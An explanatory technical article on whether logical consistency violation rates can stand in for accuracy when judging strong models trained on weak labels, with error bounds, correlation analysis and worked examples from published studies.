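# Logical consistency violation rates as proxies for a strong model's accuracy

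## Judging a strong model when nobody can label its answers

A language model's violation rate is the share of question sets on which its answers contradict one another. Each set contains questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way, such as whether a claim is true and whether its negation is true. Measuring the rate requires no answer key, which makes it an attractive proxy for accuracy on questions that nobody can mark, and researchers have tried it on chess positions, forecasts, legal judgments and exam questions. How well it tracks accuracy is much less clear, especially for a model that learned its task from a less capable teacher.

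### Training a strong model on weak labels

The standard version of that situation comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study people supervising a model that knows more than they do. No such model was available across most tasks, so they put a small language model in the place of the people. A gold label, in what follows, is the correct answer to a question, whether or not the evaluator knows it. The procedure has three steps:

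1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels, which means training it further on one particular task. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh batch of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak supervisor's labels, errors included. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on this task with perfect teaching.

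The student usually lands somewhere between the supervisor and the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses where:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling model 80% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied every one of its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0.

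Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat the weak labels it learned from because pretraining has already given the larger model a good grasp of the task, and the labels mostly draw out what it knows. When they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language benchmarks. Students recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. EleutherAI's interpretability team repeated the exercise with openly available models, using a Qwen model of half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama model of eight billion. The student recovered some of the gap on all 21 datasets that left any room for improvement.

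In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a far higher PGR. Two people first spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine research agents running on Anthropic's model Claude then reached 0.97 in five days. When the team applied one of the agents' leading methods to a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The agents never saw the gold labels, but they could submit as often as they liked to a remote server that held the labels and returned a PGR each time. That feedback isn't available when nobody can label the answers. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, says the team chose this "crisp" problem because its outcome is verifiable, and contrasts it with "fuzzier" work that is much harder to verify.

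### Where the gold labels run out

In the situation that the experiment imitates, there is no such server. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that no gold labels will exist when a superhuman model solves tasks that people cannot evaluate. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where people can't tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run. A strong student is most useful on the questions its supervisor can't answer and therefore can't mark.

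More careful marking would not necessarily help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of its examples is deciding how much a set of safety tests reveals about an AI system's behavior in situations too dangerous to try out. Human labels on such a task are wrong in a consistent direction, so collecting more of them does not average out the error. Training a model to win human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that survive tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

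Sometimes the correct answer only becomes available later. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark of 3,000 checks on events that resolve in 2028. Until then, anyone deciding which forecasting model to trust has to judge by something other than outcomes.

Someone still has to choose among the dozens of models that a single fine-tuning project yields, including checkpoints saved at different moments, runs with different settings, and students of different supervisors. Students often improve early in training and then get worse as they start fitting the supervisor's errors, so the choice of checkpoint can matter a good deal. On language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment according to gold labels added 15 percentage points of PGR over training to the end, and 10 points over stopping at the best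 moment according to weak labels. They rightly call the gold-label version cheating, because nobody would have gold labels in the case they care about.

Agreement with weak labels is a poor measure of a strong student's accuracy because it rewards imitating the weak supervisor, and a student that imitates the supervisor perfectly has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. EleutherAI also used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, because it had no better signal, and concluded that real applications would need a validation signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

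Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabeled data alone cannot determine which mixture of weak supervisors will produce the best student. They construct two worlds in which everything observable without gold labels is identical, yet the best mixture differs. A limited number of gold labels is enough to identify the best mixture. The proof covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Fine-tuned language models do not meet this condition, so the proof does not rule out comparing them without labels. It does suggest that the comparison must draw on some knowledge beyond the questions and the models' outputs. A consistency check uses knowledge of how the correct answers to several questions relate, which an evaluator can have without knowing the correct answer to any one of them.

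### The form of a consistency check

The definition in general use comes from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A check consists of two relations, P and Q. If the inputs x₁, …, xₙ satisfy P, then their correct answers must satisfy Q. Writing f(x) for the model's answer to x, the model is consistent with the rule when

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

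for all inputs. A violation is a set of inputs for which P holds while the model's answers break Q. A person can verify P by looking at the questions and Q by looking at the answers, and neither step calls for a gold label.

Their everyday example is that a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. This relation between the two questions is P. It implies Q, that the probability of winning the cup can't exceed the probability of surviving the group stage. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. At least one of these numbers is wrong. The evaluator can't tell which, but can detect the error without knowing anything about football or waiting for the final.

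The same reasoning applies to systems that play better than any human judge. A chess position without pawns or castling rights has the same value after the board is rotated. Fluri and colleagues tested such symmetries on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, and found rare positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. They preferred rules without exceptions, so that every violation they found would be a real mistake, and accepted that these rules would miss other mistakes.

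Software engineers have long faced this problem. A test oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is right, and many programs have no practical oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) describe a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Nobody can confirm by hand that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program both ways and compare the results. In their worked example, a faulty program returns a plausible distance of 34, and the bug is revealed by the reversed query together with separate queries for two legs of the route. They also discuss a related technique, in which a second program verifies the output of the first, and note that passing this check does not guarantee a correct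 output.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied the method to three language models. They ran about 560,000 tests using 36 rules, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer", and found an average failure rate of 18%. When they checked 937 of the violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults in the model. A rule like this can hold by construction in a network with two-way links, but in ordinary language somebody has to judge whether it holds, because swapping in a synonym can change a sentence's correct answer. If the 60% held for all the violations, the failure rate would fall from 18% to about 11%. A raw violation rate therefore partly reflects the quality of the questions.

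### Violation rate, accuracy and Brier score

The violation rate is the share of checks on which the model's answers break the rule. A model that fails 30 of 200 checks has a violation rate of 15%. Each check contains several answers, so 15% is not the share of answers that are wrong.

When the answers are probabilities, the evaluator also has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as a violation. A model that gives an event a probability of 50% and its negation 51% has broken a law of probability, but few people would consider that a serious error. Paleka and colleagues score each discrepancy and count it as a failure if the score reaches a fixed threshold, which they set at the score for answers of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation. A stricter threshold would give the same model a higher violation rate, so rates from two evaluations are comparable only if both used the same threshold.

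Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the gold label. For probabilities, the usual counterpart is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Accuracy and the Brier score both require gold labels, so only the violation rate can be computed without them.

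### Flagging, ranking and estimating

People who propose the violation rate as a proxy for accuracy can mean quite different things by it.

An evaluator can use consistency checks to flag individual answers, holding back any answer that fails the checks built around it. This works to the extent that a model's wrong answers fail more often than its right ones. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that inconsistent answers to finance questions had about eight times the odds of being wrong, although 60% of the wrong answers were consistent.

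Violation rates can also be used to rank several models, which works if the order of their violation rates matches the order of their accuracies. Paleka and colleagues use them this way when they compare forecasting models by their inconsistency and then by their Brier scores. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports consistency scores for 26 models under rewordings of the same question. Newer models tend to score higher, and the scores were a useful indicator of correctness. Ranking assumes that no model was trained on the check itself. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for keeping the same preference when two replies swapped positions. A low violation rate on that check would mainly show that the training had worked.

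The most demanding use of violation rates is to estimate a model's accuracy as a number, such as 83%. This requires fitting a conversion from violation rates to accuracy on models whose answers have gold labels, then trusting it for a model whose answers have none.

A proxy can help flag a model's likely errors but fail to rank models by accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests a very simple check, which is to ask the same question 50 times and measure the share of answers that agree. Within every model tested, questions with more agreement were more often answered correctly. The link was weak to moderate, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match, so agreement had some value for flagging errors. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, with average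 agreement of 89% against 82%, while its majority answer was right 48% of the time against 52%. Ranking the two by consistency would have favored the larger model, with no gain in accuracy.

Violation rates can rank students correctly without determining their accuracies. If three students have violation rates of 4%, 8% and 12%, ranking them by those rates gives the correct order whether their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% or 60%, 55% and 50%. Conversely, accuracy estimates that are never off by more than three points can still place a student with 81% accuracy above one with 84%.

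Ranking is difficult when gaps are that small. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested several label-free predictors of accuracy on text from different cities and product categories. Predictors that correlated well with accuracy often still gave unstable rankings, and rankings became more reliable as the true differences grew. The finding carries over only by analogy, because their predictors were not consistency checks and they ranked datasets, whereas a weak-to-strong project would rank models. But two checkpoints of the same student may well differ by only a point or two, which would make them harder to rank reliably.

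What a consistency check must provide depends on the decision. Picking the best checkpoint only requires ranking the candidates. Deciding whether to act on a particular answer requires flagging answers that are likely to be wrong. Reporting performance gap recovered (PGR) requires the accuracy of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, and without gold labels there is no ceiling model to measure.

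## What a violation proves about error, and what a clean record leaves open

Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, as with "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is not larger than 72". If a model answers yes to both or no to both, exactly one of its answers is wrong. If it answers yes to one and no to the other, its answers are consistent, and either both are right or both are wrong.

### Bounds on the error rate

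Suppose an evaluator puts n such pairs to a model and finds a violation rate of v. The vn contradictory pairs contain one error each. The other (1 − v)n pairs contain no errors at best and two each at worst. So the total number of errors lies between vn and vn + 2(1 − v)n, which is (2 − v)n. Dividing by the 2n answers gives bounds on the error rate ε, the share of answers that are wrong:

v/2 ≤ ε ≤ 1 − v/2

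A model that contradicts itself on 15% of pairs gets between 7.5% and 92.5% of its answers wrong. A model that never contradicts itself could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. The violation rate determines the error rate exactly only when the model contradicts itself on every pair, in which case half of its answers are wrong.

No analysis of the same answers can narrow these bounds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) prove this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for a closely related quantity, the rate at which two models accept the same false claim. Their argument also works here. If we swap which of the two claims is true in any pair that the model answered consistently, the model's answers stay the same, but two right answers become two wrong ones. Gorbett and colleagues call it a flip when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks just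 like a correct verdict.

Narrowing the bounds requires an assumption about the truth. The usual assumption is that the model does better than chance, which lowers the upper bound on its error rate to 50%. Even then, a model with no violations could have any error rate below 50%.

The lower bound also requires each pair to contain exactly one true claim. "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" make a valid pair, but the same template fails when the two numbers are equal, because both claims are then false and a model that rejects both is right. If a share m of the pairs is malformed in this way, the evaluator can be sure only that a share v − m of the pairs are real violations, and the lower bound drops to (v − m)/2.

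### Error correlation

Where the error rate falls between the bounds depends on how often the model gets both questions of a pair wrong. The error correlation ρ measures how strongly errors on the two questions are associated. At ρ = 1, the model gets either both questions wrong or neither. At ρ = 0, an error on one question doesn't change the chance of an error on the other. At ρ = −1, which is possible only when the error rate is one half, the model always gets exactly one of the two wrong.

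Assume for now that the model is wrong equally often on both questions, at rate ε. From the definition of a correlation,

P(both wrong) = ε² + ρε(1 − ε)

The ε² is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap due to correlation. A violation occurs when exactly one answer is wrong. Each question is the only wrong one with probability ε − P(both wrong), and there are two questions, so

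v = 2[ε − ε² − ρε(1 − ε)] = 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ)

An evaluator who knew ρ could turn this around and solve for the error rate:

ε = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2v/(1 − ρ))

The two solutions add up to 1. With v = 0.18 and ρ = 0, the model is wrong either 10% or 90% of the time. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) face the same ambiguity in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, where they estimate the accuracy of several classifiers at once. Reversing every true label and replacing each error rate with 1 minus that rate fits the data equally well. When their logical constraints don't resolve the ambiguity, they assume that most of the classifiers beat chance, which amounts to choosing the smaller solution.

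Nobody can measure ρ without gold labels, so it is tempting to set it to zero and treat the errors as independent. How much this matters is clear from a violation rate of 7.5%, which fits all of the following:

| Error correlation ρ | Error rate ε (smaller solution) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.85 | 50% |

If the true correlation ρ is 0.8, assuming independence understates the error rate by a factor of six. A rough estimate of ρ doesn't help much either, since raising it from 0.8 to 0.85 doubles the estimated error rate.

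Correlations this high occur in practice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on reworded questions, including a sample from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original wordings correctly. When it did, its majority answer across the paraphrases was wrong 11.3% of the time, and when it didn't, the majority answer was right 7.2% of the time. These figures imply a ρ of about 0.81, if a refusal to answer counts as an error. The original and majority answers differed in correctness on 9% of the questions, compared with the 47% expected if errors were independent. The same calculation gives a ρ between 0.65 and 0.82 for the four OpenAI models in the study. The correlation between two single wordings could be somewhat different, because stray answers affect a majority vote less.

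GPT-4.1 also illustrates the risk of taking the smaller solution. It failed to answer 62% of the original questions correctly. Even an evaluator who knew the right ρ would have put its error rate at 38% if they assumed the model was right more often than not.

The formula's other assumption, equal error rates on both questions, often fails for negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on whether conclusions containing words such as "probably" and "might" follow from a premise. Depending on the phrasing, the models averaged 68% to 71% on affirmative questions and only 29% to 58% on negated ones. The bounds above still hold because they concern the error rate across all the answers, but the formula with ρ becomes an approximation.

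### How the worse student can look better

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two students. Student A is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent. Student B is wrong 25% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.8. Each answers 400 pairs:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε | 10% | 25% |
| Error correlation ρ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pairs with both answers right | 324 | 285 |
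| Pairs with exactly one wrong | 72 | 30 |
| Pairs with both wrong | 4 | 85 |
| Violation rate v | 18% | 7.5% |

Student B makes two and a half times as many errors as A but has less than half A's violation rate. Of A's 80 wrong answers, 72 are in contradictory pairs, compared with 30 of B's 200. In general, the share of wrong answers in contradictory pairs is (1 − ε)(1 − ρ), which is 90% for A and 15% for B.

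With an error rate of 25%, B would look better than A at any ρ above 0.52, so the example doesn't depend on an extreme correlation. If the two students had the same ρ, their violation rates would rank them correctly, provided that both were wrong less than half the time. The evaluator can therefore rank students without knowing ρ, if it knows that ρ is similar across them. Assuming this is risky with weak-to-strong students, because a student that has learned its supervisor's systematic errors will repeat them across related questions and so have a high ρ.

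### Each check catches only some errors

A model that answers yes to everything has a violation rate of 100% on negation pairs and 0% on paraphrase pairs. If yes is the correct answer to half of the original questions, its accuracy is 50% on both sets of questions, but the error correlation ρ is −1 for the negation pairs and 1 for the paraphrase pairs. The correlation therefore depends on both the model and the check, so an estimate of ρ from one kind of check may be useless for another.

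Survey researchers call the human version of this habit acquiescence bias, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a tendency to agree with any assertion in a question whatever its content. Some language models come close to always agreeing. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen 3 model that Hasan and colleagues tested, was right on 94% of the questions where the correct answer was yes and on 9.5% of those where it was no. This bias is not visible in its overall accuracy of 55%. Its answer rates imply that it contradicted itself on more than 80% of the pairs consisting of a question and its negation, whereas two affirmative wordings of the same question would have received different answers at most about 6% of the time.

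Models can also lean toward no, and several in the study did so strongly. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its two accuracies, on questions where yes was correct and on questions where no was. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a coin flip scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the result describes quick, direct answers. Computing this score requires gold labels, but negation pairs can reveal a bias without them. Exactly half of the correct answers in such pairs are yes, so a model that says yes 90% of the time is biased toward yes.

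A bias toward yes also makes negation checks look more powerful than they are. Gorbett and colleagues took cases where two models accepted the same false claim and measured how often both had also accepted the true claim, a contradiction that exposes the shared error. With the models' ordinary answers, the share was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset. After the researchers raised the threshold for a yes to remove the bias, it was 30% to 78%.

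They found a similar effect of training when they read the models' judgments from their internal activations, using small classifiers called probes. For one type of probe, contradictions exposed 59% to 98% of the shared errors when the probes had trained on one claim of each pair, and 37% to 48% when they had trained on both. Training on both claims pushes a classifier toward consistent answers, so more of its remaining errors are flips.

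Improvement on one consistency check need not carry over to another. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer the two together. The share of cases with a large discrepancy fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation pairs but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases.

### Why rules alone cannot single out the true answers

One might hope that enough different checks would close the gaps. Take three statements about a football team: it wins the World Cup, it reaches the final, and it survives the group stage. Each implies the next. There are eight ways to answer yes or no to all three, and four of them obey the implications:

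- yes, yes, yes
- no, yes, yes
- no, no, yes
- no, no, no

The true set of answers must be one of these four, so three of the seven wrong sets pass every check and four fail. Whether a wrong set passes doesn't depend on how many of its answers are wrong. If the team goes out in the group stage, a model that answers yes to all three questions gets them all wrong but passes, while a model that answers yes, no, no gets only the first wrong but fails.

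No consistency check can distinguish the true answers from another set of answers that obeys its rule, because both pass. Adding more checks doesn't help if the other set obeys their rules too. Stated probabilities can likewise satisfy every law of probability and still be far from the truth.

Contrast-consistent search is meant to find a language model's knowledge by training a probe on the model's activations, without gold labels. The training rewards the probe for being confident and for giving a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any way of sorting the questions into yes and no, however arbitrary, earns a perfect score as long as the probe gives the opposite answer to each negation.

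The theorem only establishes that such probes exist, so an experiment also tested what training finds in practice. It added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing movie reviews. Many training runs produced a probe that detected the added word perfectly, while accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%.

### What more constraints can cure

Adding constraints reduces the number of wrong answers that can pass. In a chain of ten statements, each implying the next, only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers are consistent, so at most 10 of the 1,023 wrong sets pass. A model that answered at random would almost certainly fail. But if the statements are about how far a team will go in a tournament, a model that is wrong about this and answers all ten questions accordingly will pass every time. The number of wrong sets that pass is therefore a poor guide to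 the probability that a real model's errors will pass.

Implications can also distinguish a model that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong. Reversing both answers in a negation pair leaves them consistent, but reversing "no, yes, yes" in the football example gives "yes, no, no", which breaks the chain. Platanios and colleagues use such asymmetries, with rules like "every cat is an animal". The asymmetry doesn't always help, since reversing "yes, yes, yes" gives "no, no, no", and both pass.

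The guaranteed minimum number of errors is the smallest number of answers that would have to change for every check to pass. More checks can also raise this minimum, but it need not rise with each new violation. If five checks share a question, one wrong answer may break all five, and those five violations prove only one error.

That minimum does not identify which answers to change. Suppose the model says that the team will win the cup, will not reach the final and will survive the group stage. Changing the first answer to no makes the set consistent, and so does changing the second to yes. The rules don't favor either change, and the two resulting sets disagree about whether the team reaches the final. This may be part of why *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), which tries to make models more consistent, reports no effective method for making answers both consistent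 and true.

Adding more of the same kind of check has diminishing returns. A tenth paraphrase may catch an occasional error that the first nine missed, but it won't reveal a stable misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 more random samples all match it in meaning. A model with many such errors can do well on any test that measures only variation.

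Comparing a model with a second one doesn't remove this limit. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out that disagreement between two models proves that they can't both be perfect, while complete agreement rules out nothing. In one example, GPT-4 and a panel of people each judged 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the first reply, the second or a tie. From the number of times each judge gave each verdict, Corrada-Emmanuel calculates that no answer key would make both judges more than 46% accurate on all three verdicts. If their verdicts had all matched, both judges could have been perfect.

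Ruling out a consistent but false set of answers requires a fact about the world. Once we learn that the team reached the final, only two of the four consistent sets of answers remain, and we can see that a model that predicted an early exit was wrong.

### Multiple-choice answers

With more than two options, a violation proves less about how many answers are right. Rewording a four-option question leaves the correct option unchanged. If a model picks different options for the two wordings, at least one pick is wrong, and both are wrong if the correct option is a third one. If the picks match, they are still either both right or both wrong. The lower bound on the error rate stays at v/2, where v is the violation rate, but the upper bound rises to 1 for any v. At a violation rate of 100%, the error rate can be anywhere from 50% to 100%, whereas for yes/no questions it had to be exactly 50%.

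There is some compensation, since two wrong answers can now contradict each other. If c is the chance that two wrong picks coincide, the formula becomes

v = 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) + (1 − c) × P(both wrong)

For yes/no questions, c is 1 and the extra term is zero. If models chose at random among the wrong options, c would be 1/3 with four options and 1/9 with ten, and most double errors would show up as violations.

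Real models' wrong answers are much less scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked two Qwen3 models each question eight times and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincided. On tests with four and ten options, they coincided between 59% and 77% of the time. Switching on the models' reasoning mode raised this rate in every comparison.

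The difference is enough to determine whether violation rates rank students A and B correctly. On a ten-option test with randomly scattered errors, A would have a violation rate of 18.9% and B one of 26.4%, so A, the better student, would rank first. If wrong picks coincided 77% of the time, the rates would be 18.2% for A and 12.4% for B, and B would again rank first.

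## Building and scoring negation, paraphrase and monotonicity checks

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or 1,220 counting every variant. Nobody could check the answers yet, because the events hadn't been decided. Of the 380, 175 tested negation, 104 tested paraphrase, 50 tested monotonicity (the rule that some quantities can only rise or only fall over time), and 51 tested Bayes' rule, which relates conditional probabilities. The models reasoned in writing before giving a number, and the researchers asked each question three times and kept the median. Both models are long out of date, but the tests still illustrate well how much a violation rate depends on how the evaluator builds and scores the checks.

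### Negation

Adding "not" to a question usually produces a valid negation pair, but questions about quantities must also cover the boundary case. In one pair from the 2023 tests, the first question is whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the second is whether half or less will be. If the second question used "less than half" instead, both answers would be no for a Senate with exactly 50 women. A person can verify a pair without any forecasting skill by checking that the two claims can't both be true or both be false.

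Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, take true claims from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related, and negate them by replacing one name so that the claim becomes false. For example, the claim that Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam becomes the claim that an Iranian village is. Software can do this at scale, but the method depends on the original being recorded as true in the database. If nobody knows whether the original is true, both claims may be false, and for a relation like "won the Nobel Prize in Literature" both may be true. Without gold labels, only a literal negation is sure to have the opposite truth value.

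For answers given as probabilities, Fluri and colleagues measured the size of the violation as

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1|

so a model that gives an event 70% and its negation 55% scores 0.25. They called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. That is lenient: the forecasting benchmark by Paleka and colleagues already fails a model that answers 50% and 60%.

The negation check detects misreadings as well as a bias toward yes. Many of GPT-3.5's largest violations arose because it missed the "not", took the question for its opposite, or reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the wrong event. A model that makes such an error and answers 90% both times gets a violation score of 0.8. If it answers 50% both times, it scores 0 and the check misses the error. A model that answers 50% to everything therefore passes every negation check. With yes/no answers, a model can pass by answering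 no whenever the question contains "not" and yes otherwise.

### Paraphrase

Evaluators usually have a language model write the paraphrases. For the 2023 tests, GPT-4 wrote them and the researchers removed invalid ones by hand. They scored each question by the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts across four wordings. Adding a wording can widen this gap but never narrow it, so a model tested on four wordings will tend to look less consistent than the same model tested on two.

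The number of inconsistencies found also depends on which fact is reworded. In a separate experiment, Fluri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a breach, then reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only if the classifier had been close to 50%. When they picked the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of its "no breach" predictions flipped, as did 7% of its "breach" predictions. Picking that fact requires access to the classifier's internals, which an outside evaluator may not have.

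Any constant answer passes a paraphrase check, whatever the question.

### Implication and monotonicity

Knowledge graphs are a convenient source of pairs in which one claim implies another. For example, if an animal is a golden retriever, it is a dog and therefore a mammal. Joining two claims with "and" also produces such pairs, because the joint claim implies each part. Ghosh and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B accepted a joint claim about gymnastics in Brazil and at the 2012 Olympics but rejected the part about Brazil on its own.

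Of the four ways to answer such a pair, only accepting the first claim and rejecting the second is a violation. A model that rejects the first claim therefore passes however it answers the second, and a model that accepts every claim or rejects every claim always passes.

Monotonicity extends the idea to a series. The men's 100-meter record can't get slower, and the number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall. Fluri and colleagues asked for such quantities in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. They computed the rank correlation r between the five forecasts and the order they should follow, and scored the violation as

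(1 − r)/2

The score runs from 0 for the right order to 1 for the exact reverse. Only the order counts, so a record that worsens by a hundredth of a second scores the same as one that worsens by half a second. Swapping two neighboring forecasts gives r = 0.9 and a score of 0.05. A single misplaced forecast raises the score above the 0.2 threshold for a strong violation only if it is at least three places from where it belongs. The share of strong violations therefore understates how often a model broke the rule.

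A model can trivially obey the rule by repeating today's figure for every year, but the rank correlation of a constant series is undefined, so the evaluator has to decide how to score that answer.

The same principle applies to decisions such as bail, where a worse criminal record should never make release more likely. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and made ten altered versions of each, five worse and five better, by changing the charge or the number of earlier offenses. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each person should get bail, and it answered yes, no or undecided. For 78 suspects, or 5%, at least one altered version moved the answer in the wrong direction.

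Most of those 78 cases involved a move to or from "undecided". A no became a yes in only three, and a yes became a no in seven. Each suspect had ten chances to fail, so the rate per comparison was below 5%. The researchers suspect the rate was low because a case consists of only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. Such a rule would pass the check even if it were legally unsound, as a rule of denying bail to everyone would be.

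They had also changed the question to whether the suspect should be granted bail, so that the rule would hold. An extra offense can't be a reason to grant bail, but it could conceivably lower the probability that the suspect commits another crime within two years, which is what earlier studies asked about.

### The 2023 results

The table gives the share of questions with a strong violation.

| Check | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
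|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on everything except Bayes' rule. Comparisons down a column mean little, because a threshold of 0.2 is stricter in some formulas than in others. The samples are also small: GPT-4's 16% on monotonicity is 8 questions out of 50, which is compatible with a long-run rate from about 8% to 29%.

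### Order and transitivity in comparisons

Evaluators often ask a model to compare things, such as which of two summaries is more coherent or which of two events happened first. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, apply three rules to such comparisons:

- Swapping the order in which the items appear should not change the winner.
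- Reversing the question, from "better" to "worse", should reverse the answer.
- If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C.

Software can generate all the variants from a list of items without rewording, but someone has to verify that the relation is transitive. "Earlier than" is transitive, but "better" may not be if the question doesn't specify what counts as good, because a judge could apply a different standard to each pair.

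Liu and colleagues score the first two rules by the share of pairs that pass. For transitivity, they draw sets of items and measure the share with no cycles, where a cycle is a chain of wins that leads back to its start. When Mistral-7B judged summaries, 95.1% of its five-item sets had no cycles, but only 59.9% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order of the pair was swapped. In the extreme case, a model that always picks the first item would produce a ranking with no cycles if the evaluator always presented pairs in list order, but it would fail every swap test.

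Asking for written reasoning before each verdict lowered transitivity on the summaries for all ten models. For DeepSeek's chat model, it fell from 93.1% to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may lead a model to apply different standards to different pairs.

A pass/fail test for cycles scores a set with one cycle the same as a thoroughly scrambled one. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* uses a more gradual score. The model compares every pair of items in both orders, and each answer becomes an arrow from one item to the other. An algorithm then looks for the ranking that best fits the arrows, and the score is the number of arrows that point backward in that ranking, divided by the number of pairs. Finding the best ranking is computationally hard, so the algorithm approximates it, and the score is an upper bound on the inconsistency.

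A model that always names the first item gets the worst possible score, because every pair has two opposing arrows. Any fixed ranking, including alphabetical order, gets a perfect score of 0. Many of the tested models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, but these mistakes raised their scores only because the models made them inconsistently. A model that reversed east and west in every comparison would also score 0, although its map would be a mirror image of the real one.

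### Faulty variants

If a variant's correct answer differs from the one the evaluator assumes, a model can fail the check by answering correctly. This happens even after manual filtering. In one example from Fluri and colleagues, the original question asks about a conflict causing at least 100 deaths, and the paraphrase asks about at least 100 casualties. Casualties usually include the wounded, so a careful forecaster would give the paraphrase a higher probability.

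Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand and found that about 60% were real faults (62% of 967 violations in the paper's detailed results). They drew three violations from each combination of model, task and rule, so a rule with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. The share of real faults among all the violations could therefore be higher or lower.

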